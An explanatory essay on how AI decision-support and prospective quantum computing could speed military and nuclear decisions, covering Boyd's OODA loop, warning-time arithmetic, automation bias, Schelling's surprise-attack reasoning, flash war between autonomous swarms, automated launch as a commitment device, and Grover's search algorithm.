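# How artificial intelligence and quantum computing speed up military decisions, and the risk of automatic response

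## How a military decision is made and where machines enter it

Military decision-making means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do about it and getting forces to do it. For most of history, staffs of officers did this work by hand. In recent years armed forces have begun to hand parts of it to artificial intelligence (AI), software that finds patterns in large volumes of data and, in its newer forms, drafts text and plans. Ukraine and Israel have used such systems in war, the United States has spread one across its major commands, and China is experimenting with its own. Armed forces are drawn to AI for its speed, but people with only seconds or minutes to judge a machine's recommendation may stop judging it. In a crisis between armed states, the machine's output could then in effect set off the response.

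A decision-support system is a program that gathers and sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who can accept or reject them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions that define one. It takes in many kinds of data, produces findings suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its information with other users, and exchanges data directly with existing military systems. An air defender might get a list of airborne objects that could be threats and the friendly units able to intercept them. A senior commander might get several courses of action to compare, each a complete option for what a force could do.

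### Boyd's four steps

The usual description of how a decision unfolds in combat comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. In his scheme, a combatant observes (collects signs of what is going on), orients (makes sense of them), decides and acts, then starts again on the changed situation. The scheme is commonly called the OODA loop, after the initials of its steps. Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s, and according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he still described it in 1989 as a plain sequence of steps.

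The idea came from air combat, where a pilot who can switch manoeuvres faster than his opponent leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his briefings, Boyd (2018) turned this into a general rule that a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's loop, so that he becomes confused and reacts too much or too little. Much of the military case for AI depends on that rule.

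In the same briefings, Boyd complained that after a run of failed American exercises and operations, the institutional response was always more sensors, more communications and better computers, a way of thinking that "emphasizes hardware as the solution". He considered orientation the most important of the four steps, because a person's experience and culture shape what he notices, what he chooses and how he acts. On that view, if a commander has misread the situation, faster data does little except lead him to the wrong action sooner.

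### One missile warning, step by step

Suppose an adversary launches ballistic missiles at the United States. Long-range missiles and air-defence computers entered service within a few years of each other in the late 1950s, so there has never been a purely manual response to this kind of attack. The closest manual example is Britain's defence against German bombers in 1940.

**Observe.** In 1940 radar operators read echoes off a screen, volunteers watched and listened for aircraft, and both telephoned in what they found. Today US satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it immediately to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*).

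**Orient.** British staff compared overlapping telephone reports, discarded duplicates and pushed counters across a large map so that controllers could see the raid as a whole. Commanders in the field had to assemble such a picture themselves, and some still did decades later. Boyd cited the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent most of the June 1967 war at subordinates' command posts or flying between them by helicopter. Gavish wanted to look his officers in the eye and hear their tone of voice. By listening to their radio networks, he once corrected what he called an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a brigade headquarters.

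In the missile case, early-warning teams look at the processed data and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They have three minutes to decide whether the missile is real or a false alarm, according to a broadcast by Ideastream Public Media (2017). Ground radars can provide a second check about ten minutes after launch. Radars detect radio echoes rather than heat, so a fault or natural event that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar echo. People still judge whether the attack is real, using information that machines have put together.

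**Decide.** A British controller looked at the map, checked which squadrons were ready, and chose. An American president would join an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, would probably brief him on his options. Planners wrote those options long beforehand, picking targets and matching weapons to them. Lawyers checked the results against the law of armed conflict, and the finished set went into a "black book" that is always kept near the president. Knight-Boyle adds that planners simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. The president can also ask for an option that is not in the book, or do nothing and wait.

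Military planners have traditionally written options in advance so that they are ready in seconds. A decision-support system can instead generate options during the event from current data, so that they fit the situation at hand. A commander can read either set equally fast, but people have spent months thinking about every line of the prepared options, while the generated ones may reach the commander before anyone else has examined them.

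**Act.** In 1940 the controller telephoned an airfield, pilots ran to their aircraft, and he steered them towards the bombers by radio. Today, after the president identifies himself with his codes and gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre transmits it to the launch crews. Software does more of this step in conventional forces. The Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system, sends target information and firing orders to artillery units after a human has approved them. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators have switched that mode on, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. This last step has therefore been automated for some forty years, but only for one narrow task. The larger recent change is in the middle of the loop, where software now helps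 interpret the situation and propose the response.

### What gets faster, and who gets the time

A study that Congress required of the Pentagon, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), divides a nuclear decision a little differently from Boyd. Its three phases are situation assessment, the development and evaluation of courses of action, and direction of the force. The division also works for conventional operations, and each phase has its own speed: how fast a force acquires information, generates options, and carries out a decision.

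Progress in one phase of a decision need not help the others. US doctrine allows 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of air strikes, and the delay lies mostly in planning. Staff must match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers, and rework the matches when they conflict. They have done much of this coordination in spreadsheets and slides. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of how this delay, which better sensors would not have shortened, repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

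Quantum computing comes up alongside AI because some planning problems involve searching or optimising over enormous numbers of combinations, and quantum algorithms could in principle solve certain problems of that type in fewer steps. Armed forces already use AI in combat operations, but quantum computers are still experimental and their military uses are mostly prospective.

How much any of this matters to a leader depends on the clock. Warning time is the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, puts the flight of a missile from Russian territory at around 30 minutes, and says that one launched from a submarine nearer the coast might arrive in half that. Decision time is the part of the warning time left for leaders to judge and choose:

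decision time = warning time − (detection + assessment + consultation + execution)

Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that this leaves a president less than ten minutes to decide. Waiting ten minutes for radar confirmation would alone use up a third of a half-hour warning.

Machines might shorten every term in the brackets, and each minute saved could go to the leader. On warning, Chambers and colleagues argue that the earlier a government accurately identifies a threat, the more time it has to develop options, consult and weigh them. Faster machines can therefore, in principle, leave more time for human judgement, but only if the organisation gives the saved minutes to the decision-maker. A force can just as well use them to strike sooner, which gives the leader no extra time to decide.

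The ten-minute figure applies only to the choice to launch before the incoming warheads land. Bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may survive an attack, so a president could decide to wait. Some analysts doubt that any president would treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Chambers and colleagues agree that a president can always wait and gather more information, but they warn that in some circumstances this could leave the country in a worse position, and they recommend keeping the ability to strike promptly. The time pressure comes partly from the speed of missiles and partly from what a government wants to be able to do before they arrive.

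### Where the human stands

Discussions of military AI commonly classify systems by the role a person plays. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, no person is involved. A system's category can change with its operating mode. An air-defence battery that waits for an operator's consent has a human in the loop, but in automatic mode it has a human on the loop, at least while the operator can still intervene. The ability to intervene is of little use if the engagement ends before the operator has understood it.

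These labels describe formal powers, so two more terms are needed. An automatic response is an action triggered by a machine's output without a separate human decision. Nominal approval is human approval that the rules require but that adds no independent check of the machine's output. Rules that require a human decision forbid automatic response but do not prevent nominal approval, because a person who approves everything on the screen still complies with them.

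Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, explain how a system can shape the framing of a decision before a human formally authorises the use of force. In their example, intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and receives strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

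As described, this is a real decision because three people consider a trade-off that the system has presented to them. It could easily become a formality. If nobody opens the sources, asks what the ranking left out or has time to question the harm estimate, the same three people can give the same consent without adding any judgment of their own. The paperwork would look identical, and the approval rate would not reveal the difference, because officers who accept 99 recommendations in 100 may be approving them without scrutiny or carefully checking the work of a very accurate machine.

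Official assurances tend to address only the risk of automatic response. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true of a headquarters where human approval has become a formality.

### Too much trust and too little

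Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In the missile case, a warning officer would overlook signs of a real launch because the screen showed no warning. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong guidance, as when the officer reports an attack that exists only in the data.

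Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

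Kahn and colleagues treat calibrated use, in which a person neither over-trusts nor under-trusts a machine's advice, as the aim. Frequent agreement with a machine does not prove bias, since agreeing with a reliable machine is sensible. Nominal approval can also occur without bias. An officer who distrusts the system, but has twenty seconds and no other source of information, may approve its recommendation because he cannot check it.

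## Strategic theory: why speed could push rivals towards automatic response, and why it might not

Time pressure inside one headquarters can turn human approval into a formality, and a rival adds to that pressure. If two armed states each believe that the other could gain by striking first, each has a reason to decide faster and, in the extreme, to let a machine decide. Strategists worked out much of this reasoning in the late 1950s, with bombers and early missiles in mind, and writers on military AI have built on it since. Their arguments describe what leaders would have reason to do under stated assumptions, not how often leaders do it.

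### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its name in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The version that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on without end. Both men therefore have a reason to fire, even though they only want to avoid being shot.

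Two states are in the same position if surprise brings an advantage, even if neither wants a war. Schelling worried that a small temptation to attack on each side, too small to cause an attack by itself, might grow as each government considered that the other was afraid, and then that its own fear gave the other more reason to be afraid.

He then asked whether this would happen to players who calculate calmly, and found that in the simplest case it does not. Suppose each side gets a value of 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best result for both. Now add a known chance that either side attacks when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for each, planning to hold back is worth 0.64 to each side when both do so, while attacking a rival who plans to hold back is worth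 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and thinking about each other's fears does not change that. If the chance is 80% for each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these values, the players switch from holding back to attacking at 50%. Fear does not build up gradually as the chance rises towards that point. Below it, the only attacks are the irrational or mistaken ones that the players already allowed for, and above it war is certain.

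Schelling found two ways in which the danger can build up. One is nervousness. A frightened man is more likely to shoot, the other man sees this and becomes frightened too, and each man's fear keeps increasing the other's.

The other way requires only an imperfect warning system, not nervousness. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will therefore sensibly set its system to react to less evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival sees the increased danger and makes its own system more sensitive in turn. Whether these adjustments settle down or keep escalating depends on how steeply false alarms rise as missed attacks fall. Schelling called this kind of system the "rational, mechanical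 counterpart" of nervousness when facing the burglar.

In that model, the danger grows through automatic response, because a false alarm leads straight to an attack. Having a person check the alarm before anyone fires weakens the link between the two sides' fears, but a person who approves the attack without checking does nothing to weaken it.

### What one alarm is worth

The value of checking an alarm depends on how believable the alarm was to begin with. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a warning system raises the alarm in 99% of real attacks and on 0.1% of occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that, before the alarm, the chance of an attack on any one occasion was 1 in 10,000.

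Out of a million such occasions, 100 are attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, but the system raises a false alarm on about 1,000 of them. So of roughly 1,100 alarms only 99 are real, which is 9%. The general formula, with *p* for the chance of attack before the alarm, is

chance of attack after an alarm = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

In a crisis, leaders may put the prior chance of an attack at 1 in 100. The same alarm from the same equipment then implies a 91% chance that the attack is real. This reasoning is correct if the 1 in 100 is. But if that figure came from leaders' fear of what the other side fears, the alarm only makes their fear more convincing to them.

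A second alarm from an independent sensor raises the probability of a real attack from 9% to 99%, while the absence of one makes a false alarm far more likely. A leader can get this evidence by waiting for ground radar to confirm or contradict a satellite. The evidence is weaker if the same natural event or software fault can affect both sensors. If this makes the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms raise the probability to only about 16%. If the second sensor always repeated both the first one's mistakes and its correct detections, it would add nothing.

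| Illustration | Chance of attack before any alarm | Chance after the alarm or alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, one alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, one alarm | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Calm, two independent alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Calm, two alarms that share half their false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| Calm, one alarm, false-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |

The last row shows the optimistic case, in which AI cuts false alarms tenfold. A single alarm in calm times would then deserve much more attention than before, though it would still be wrong about half the time. AI could also do harm. Satellites and radars fail in different ways, but if one program processes both feeds, an error in that program may appear in both, and a commander could mistake it for independent confirmation.

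Nobody can properly measure rates such as the 99% and the 0.1% for a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train a launch-detection program on simulated data, because no large set of real nuclear attacks exists. They could count false alarms in peacetime, but could only estimate how often the system would catch real attacks or raise false alarms in the confusion of a war.

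### When acting looks better than waiting

A leader must also decide how much certainty is enough. Again as an illustration, call F the loss from acting on a false alarm and W the loss from waiting when the attack is real. If P is the chance that the attack is real, acting carries an expected loss of (1 − P) × F and waiting carries one of P × W. Acting is the smaller loss when

P > F ÷ (F + W)

Schelling gives the same rule in a footnote, where he compares the cost of wrongly attacking with the cost of wrongly failing to attack.

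If F, the harm from starting a war by mistake, is 100 and the harm from waiting is 20, a leader should act only when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 83%. If the harm from waiting is 100, the threshold falls to 50%. A leader who comes to believe that waiting is more dangerous will therefore act on much weaker evidence, even though the alarm and the harm from a mistaken war are unchanged.

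Together the two illustrations explain why crises worry strategists. In calm times a single alarm implies a 9% chance of a real attack, far below either threshold, but in a crisis the same alarm implies 91%, which is above both. At 91%, a leader would do better to wait only if the loss from waiting fell below 10. If it fell to 5, for example, the threshold would rise to 95%, and the leader would do better to wait for a second sensor.

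Before automating a response, a government would also have to set values for P, F and W, or write a rule that implies them. In the example, the prior chance of attack is a hundred times higher in a crisis than in calm. A machine with one fixed trigger would respond too readily in calm or too slowly in a crisis. A machine that adjusted its own trigger to the level of tension would be Schelling's warning system, and the rival's machine would adjust in reply.

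Real decisions are more complicated than the formula, because a president has more than two choices and F and W are guesses about catastrophes. The formula is still useful for showing that anything making waiting look more dangerous, such as vulnerable missiles or a faster enemy, lowers the standard of proof for acting.

### Where the saved minutes go

Whether a leader can wait depends on how much time is left for the decision. In an invented but plausible example, a missile flies for 30 minutes. Detection and assessment take 8 minutes, consultation 4, and execution 8, which leaves 10 for the decision. If software saved 3 minutes on those steps, the leader would have 13.

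Then the rival deploys a weapon that arrives in 20 minutes. Even with the software, the procedure takes 17 minutes, which leaves the leader 3 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive before the procedure is finished.

In this illustration, the software helped, because without it the 20-minute weapon would have left no time to decide. But the rival's separate effort cancelled the gain, and the obvious next step is to look for more minutes to save. Once assessment and transmission are as fast as engineers can make them, most of the remaining time is spent by people talking and thinking. A government does not have to cut that time, and could move its forces out of danger instead. But if it does cut it, a programme that began by giving leaders more time to decide could end by removing them from the decision.

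Optimists stress the benefits of faster detection. Horowitz, like Chambers and colleagues, notes that it could give leaders more time. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection, but that the decision to launch must stay with the president.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that the leader would get the minutes the software saves. A program that is very accurate on average may still be wrong about a particular alarm, and with nuclear weapons at stake somebody has to check. Researchers have also found that image-recognition systems and similar programs can make mistakes that no person would make, so the checker cannot rely on a sense of what errors usually look like. Much of the processing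 is also opaque, so asking why the program reached its conclusion takes still more time. In the budget above, 4 minutes of checking would more than use up the 3 that the software saved, leaving the leader with 9 instead of 13.

This is a good objection to any claim that quicker processing automatically means longer deliberation, but it does not prove that the time is always lost. Officers have to check alarms from older equipment too, so the loss depends on how much extra checking the AI needs, which Amoroso and colleagues do not measure. A program that displayed the raw sensor data alongside its conclusion might need little. Officers might also skip the check to save time, which would be worse than a slow check.

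### Flash war

People have so far had minutes to decide, but some forms of combat would leave them seconds or less. A flash war is a conflict that escalates through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, used the phrase as the title of one part of his book *Army of None*, which includes a chapter on "an arms race in speed". The phrase echoes the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading played an essential part.

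In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer explain in detail how speed could push rivals towards automatic response. They discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, not software that advises a commander. Their argument begins with the radio link, because a remotely controlled drone has to send data to its operator and wait for a command. An autonomous drone avoids that delay, so it has a clear advantage in a fight between the two.

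This gives each side a reason to remove the operator, or at least to be ready to if the other side does. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

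Suppose two rivals both have autonomous drone swarms (large groups that coordinate among themselves), and a political crisis brings the swarms close together. If one swarm attacks, the other may have only a split second to evade or shoot back before it is destroyed, so its programmers will have set it to respond to early signs of attack. Altmann and Sauer suggest that these could be false alarms, caused by sunlight that a sensor reads as a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre by the other side, or a malfunction. If one swarm fires in error, the other detects real fire and shoots back before anyone at headquarters has noticed. Neither side could have tested how the swarms would interact, because it cannot run trials with the enemy's software.

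In Schelling's terms, both sides have set the alarm to be very sensitive and wired it to the trigger, so they have lost the time to check a warning before responding. During the Cold War, that time was several hours for bombers and 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles. Altmann and Sauer credit human double-checking during that time with catching the false alarms that both superpowers received.

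The evidence cited that programs can drive each other to extremes comes from civilian life. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was on sale for $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed, and no one had bought the book. Stock exchanges guard against similar problems with automatic trading halts, imposed by an authority that every trader must obey. States at war have no such authority above them. This difference seems more important than the textbook case, which proves only that two careless programs can produce an absurd result. Military engineers know about the danger and might build in limits, but they could do so only in their own side's system, and a limit that makes one swarm pause is a weakness that the other side might exploit.

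Altmann and Sauer say the mechanism does not start if only one side has autonomous swarms. Armed forces also have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because an autonomous system that goes wrong could destroy friendly units faster than anyone could stop it. A clash between drones is also far from a nuclear exchange, but Altmann and Sauer connect the two because swarms might attack missile launchers, antennas or command posts. An attacker might have little confidence in disarming a nuclear power this way, but the possibility alone would make that power more nervous.

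The argument therefore applies best to drones, missile defence and computer networks, where the whole engagement takes seconds. It applies less well to a nuclear decision, because software does not shorten a ballistic missile's flight time. The worry there has to be that a fast fight could spill over into the slower nuclear one.

Horowitz made that link in "When Speed Kills", an article of 2019 in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. According to the abstract of a lecture he gave on it, in Oxford Talks' *When Speed Kills*, he looked at autonomous weapons through two of their features, greater operational speed and less human control over choices on the battlefield. Fighting at machine speed can win a war sooner, and it can also lose one sooner. As NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view, fear of the quick loss could lead leaders of nuclear states to automate their ability to strike first.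 (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation in Washington.)

Horowitz's 2026 article describes how a government may fear that a conventional defeat would kill its leaders or come too fast for them to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. The government might then plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, or authorise junior commanders in advance to fire. Both postures leave less time to discover a mistake, even if the nuclear forces use no AI. Horowitz also gives the counterargument that nuclear planners have always expected to use these weapons when a conventional war goes badly, so they already allow for stress and haste. He adds that a rapid defeat would not by itself destroy a country's ability to retaliate. These arguments are weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, because an attack on those networks affects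 both.

### Automation as a commitment

In the arguments above, governments slide into automation because they fear responding too late. They might also choose it to frighten the other side.

If a country can answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, then attacking it is suicidal, and a threat to do so is hard to believe. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can create a situation that might get out of hand, rather than threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. The danger is believable because everyone knows that governments under pressure do not fully control events. A decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, or on an officer with delegated authority who judges differently from the president. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one of them can move closer to the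 edge and so raise the risk that both fall.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this to machines. A leader who has to give the order himself may back down at the last moment, and his opponent knows it. A program set to launch under certain conditions will launch even if doing so has become ruinous, unless its designers programmed it to take that into account. By switching the program on, the leader gives up the chance to back down. The standard comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

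Governments have sought similar effects by other means, such as making public threats that would be humiliating to abandon or giving officers in the field authority to fire. The Soviet Perimeter system used the second method, passing launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker if the leadership fell silent. Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are more concerned about offensive use. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and announces that automated nuclear forces will respond if NATO comes to help. Their survey of British members of parliament and the public gave the idea some support, though it was uneven. They do not recommend the method and call it incredibly dangerous.

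The argument has a practical weakness. A commitment works only if the opponent knows about it and believes it is irreversible. Software is harder to see than a steering wheel in the road, and Altmann and Sauer remark that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a single checkbox on a screen. A leader could announce an automatic launch system that did not exist, or keep a secret way to turn off one that did, and a clever opponent would suspect both. The leader could invite inspectors to look at the code, but that would reveal how to defeat the system, and he could change the code the next day.

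According to Horowitz, one of the main reasons to doubt the gloomier predictions about AI and nuclear weapons is that political leaders want to control escalation themselves and armed forces want full control over their most destructive weapons. Only an unusual or desperate leader would give up that control.

An automatic system could also respond to a false alarm. In the illustration above, a machine that responded to a single alarm in calm times would be wrong ten times out of eleven. A human could discover the error in time and stop the response, but the threat was supposed to be believable because nobody could stop it. A government could reduce the risk by activating the system only in a crisis, or by requiring several independent signs of attack. These precautions help, but a system that nobody can call off still leaves nobody able to correct an error. And if both rivals commit themselves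 to automatic response, neither gains anything.

### Forces that can afford to wait

All of these pressures weaken if a country can absorb an attack and still retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. This makes W smaller in the threshold rule. If submarines at sea will survive whatever happens in the next half hour, a leader loses less by waiting and can demand better evidence. People could still die in the attack, but firing early would save them only if it destroyed weapons that the enemy had not yet launched.

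Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article in *Air Force Magazine*, for strategic forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" as soon as the warning lights flashed. In his mathematical work, he also argued that a state is sometimes safer if it visibly gives up part of its own ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival then has less reason to strike first. The state may even gain by paying to improve the rival's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

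Horowitz bases his forecast on second-strike capability. He argues that the more confident a nuclear state is that its forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. States that feel vulnerable might find automation more tempting, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples. He adds that autocratic rulers who distrust their own officers might prefer a machine that cannot disobey. This claim is more useful than a general statement that AI is stabilising or destabilising, because it predicts which states would automate. Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to test it.

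But AI might undermine the confidence on which his forecast rests. Drones that watch continuously, together with programs that combine their images with other intelligence, could help an attacker track mobile missile launchers. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through. If a government came to believe that its hidden forces could be found, W would rise and the pressure to act quickly would return.

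Horowitz thinks this is harder than it sounds. An attacker would have to track nearly all the launchers at the same moment, pass their locations to its weapons, and hit them before they moved, while the defender did everything possible to hide them. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching an ocean would take an enormous number of sensors. Better software solves only some of these problems. But fear of this capability can do damage even if no rival has it. A government need only suspect that its submarines are visible, and it will rarely be able to find out for certain.

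### Warnings that provoke

In a commentary in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), Dennis Phua questions whether better sensing will help everyone avoid mistakes about what is happening, because detecting an event is different from understanding it. In May 2024, shortly after the inauguration of Taiwan's president, China held large exercises around Taiwan. Sensors could pick up the ships and aircraft quickly, but governments also had to work out whether China was sending a political message, trying to intimidate, or preparing for war. Several answers remained plausible while they were deciding what to do.

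In that interval, governments take precautions. They raise readiness, send out more surveillance aircraft, consult allies or make a public statement. Each step may be sensible but still look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Extra surveillance resembles a search for targets, and calls to allies resemble coalition-building. Each government then has to interpret a situation that includes reactions to its own precautions.

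The threshold rule helps explain why earlier warning could increase this effect. If the alarm is false, a precaution does much less harm than an attack. Suppose a needless alert does 5 units of harm, a mistaken attack does 100, and failing to prepare does 20. A government should then order an alert whenever the chance of an enemy attack is above 20%, but should not fire if it is below 83%. If AI provides more warnings sooner, more of them will fall between those two figures. The rival sees ships leaving port but not the calculation behind the order, so it raises its own estimate of the chance of attack and gives more weight to its next alarm.

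Better technology alone would not easily solve the problem Phua describes, because it could arise even if every sensor were accurate and every official careful. But Phua offers no case in which faster warning made a crisis worse, and he does not claim that AI played any part in the 2024 exercises. Faster warning could also ease a crisis. It gives a government more time to choose a quiet precaution over a conspicuous one, and readiness that the other side can see will sometimes deter an attack.

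Phua accepts that delay can be dangerous, and proposes four questions for leaders to ask before they act on a warning from an AI system. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it close off options before anyone knows what the warning means? Calling in extra analysts for the night raises none of these problems. Sending a fleet to sea raises at least the first, and recalling the ships is easier than undoing the effect on a rival that has seen them.

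## What quantum computing could speed up, and what it could not

A government feels more pressure to act early when it believes its rival's machines are faster, and the boldest claims about future speed concern quantum computing. Researchers can test many of these claims before the hardware exists, because the theory of computation gives the number of steps a quantum algorithm needs for a given problem, and engineers have estimated how long each step would take.

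### What armed forces expect

*Quantum Computing and Artificial Intelligence Expected to Revolutionize ISR* (2022), by strategists at NATO Allied Command Transformation, opens with an imagined crisis (ISR means intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). Intelligence suggests that China is about to build "quantum-enhanced AI" into its nuclear command and targeting systems, and the American president calls an emergency meeting of the alliance. The strategists suggest that quantum computing and AI together could make hypersonic missiles harder to stop, or missile defences better at stopping them. They worry that the new intelligence systems could cause escalation and reinforce the biases of leaders making nuclear decisions. But they name no algorithm that would do any of this, and they say mature quantum technology is "decades away".

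An undated article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes an enemy commander in a "quantum command post". Planning a brigade's manoeuvre can take days of staff work, and the writer fears that an enemy who could do it at machine speed would routinely gain the initiative. He argues that because chess programs beat grandmasters, software might also outclass the army's best tacticians, particularly if it ran on quantum hardware. But ordinary computers won those chess games, and the article does not explain what quantum hardware would add. The writer also makes the useful point that such a command post would depend on accurate data, and he therefore proposes special deception units with dummy tanks and decoy drones.

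The most careful of these accounts comes from researchers at the Czech Republic's University of Defence, who presented a study of "quantum artificial intelligence" at a conference on military technologies. According to The Quantum Insider's *How Will The Military Use Quantum Artificial Intelligence?*, they list possible uses in drone swarms, target detection, battlefield simulation, logistics, underwater acoustics and the analysis of text. A quantum processor would do one narrow part of each job and ordinary computers would do the rest. Planners might then examine more courses of action in less time. The researchers do not claim that quantum machines outperform classical ones today, and they recommend treating the technology as a tool for planning and research. ("Classical" is the usual word for ordinary computers and their algorithms.)

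### Why a quantum computer does not simply try every answer

Popular accounts often say that quantum computers will be fast because they try all the answers at once. The course material of EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning comes close to this. It says that quantum bits, or qubits, take on all states between 0 and 1 at the same time, and concludes that they offer "massive parallel computing performance" which ideally doubles with every added qubit.

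An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Describing a qubit takes two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and either can be negative. Describing ten qubits together takes 1,024 amplitudes, one for each combination of zeros and ones, and each additional qubit doubles that number.

Reading the answer requires measuring the qubits, which gives only one combination. The chance of getting a given combination is the square of its amplitude, and the other amplitudes are lost. If a quantum computer gave a million battle plans equal amplitudes, evaluated them all and was then measured, it would return one plan at random, which an officer could do without a quantum computer.

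A quantum algorithm therefore has to change the amplitudes before the measurement. It does this by interference, in which positive and negative amplitudes cancel for wrong answers and add up for right ones. A search among four options, only one of which is right, shows how this works:

1. Each option starts with an amplitude of 1/2, so each has a one in four chance of appearing.
2. The machine checks the options and flips the sign of the right one, to −1/2. The chances have not changed, because the square of −1/2 is still 1/4.
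3. The average of the four amplitudes is now 1/4. The machine reflects every amplitude about that average, which means replacing it with twice the average minus itself.
4. The three wrong options become 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The right one becomes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so a measurement is certain to find it.

One check was enough where three might have been needed, but only because the procedure made the wrong answers cancel out. People have found very effective procedures for only some problems. For others, the known gain is modest or zero.

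### Grover's search against the clock

The four-option example is the smallest case of a search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. With N options, each amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each step raises the correct option's amplitude by at most about 2/√N. That amplitude gets close to 1 after about (π/4) × √N steps, and further steps shrink it again. For a million options, the algorithm needs about 785 steps, while an ordinary computer may need up to a million checks.

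The quadratic speed-up reduces the number of steps from N to about the square root of N. Computer scientists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if the problem has no structure to exploit.

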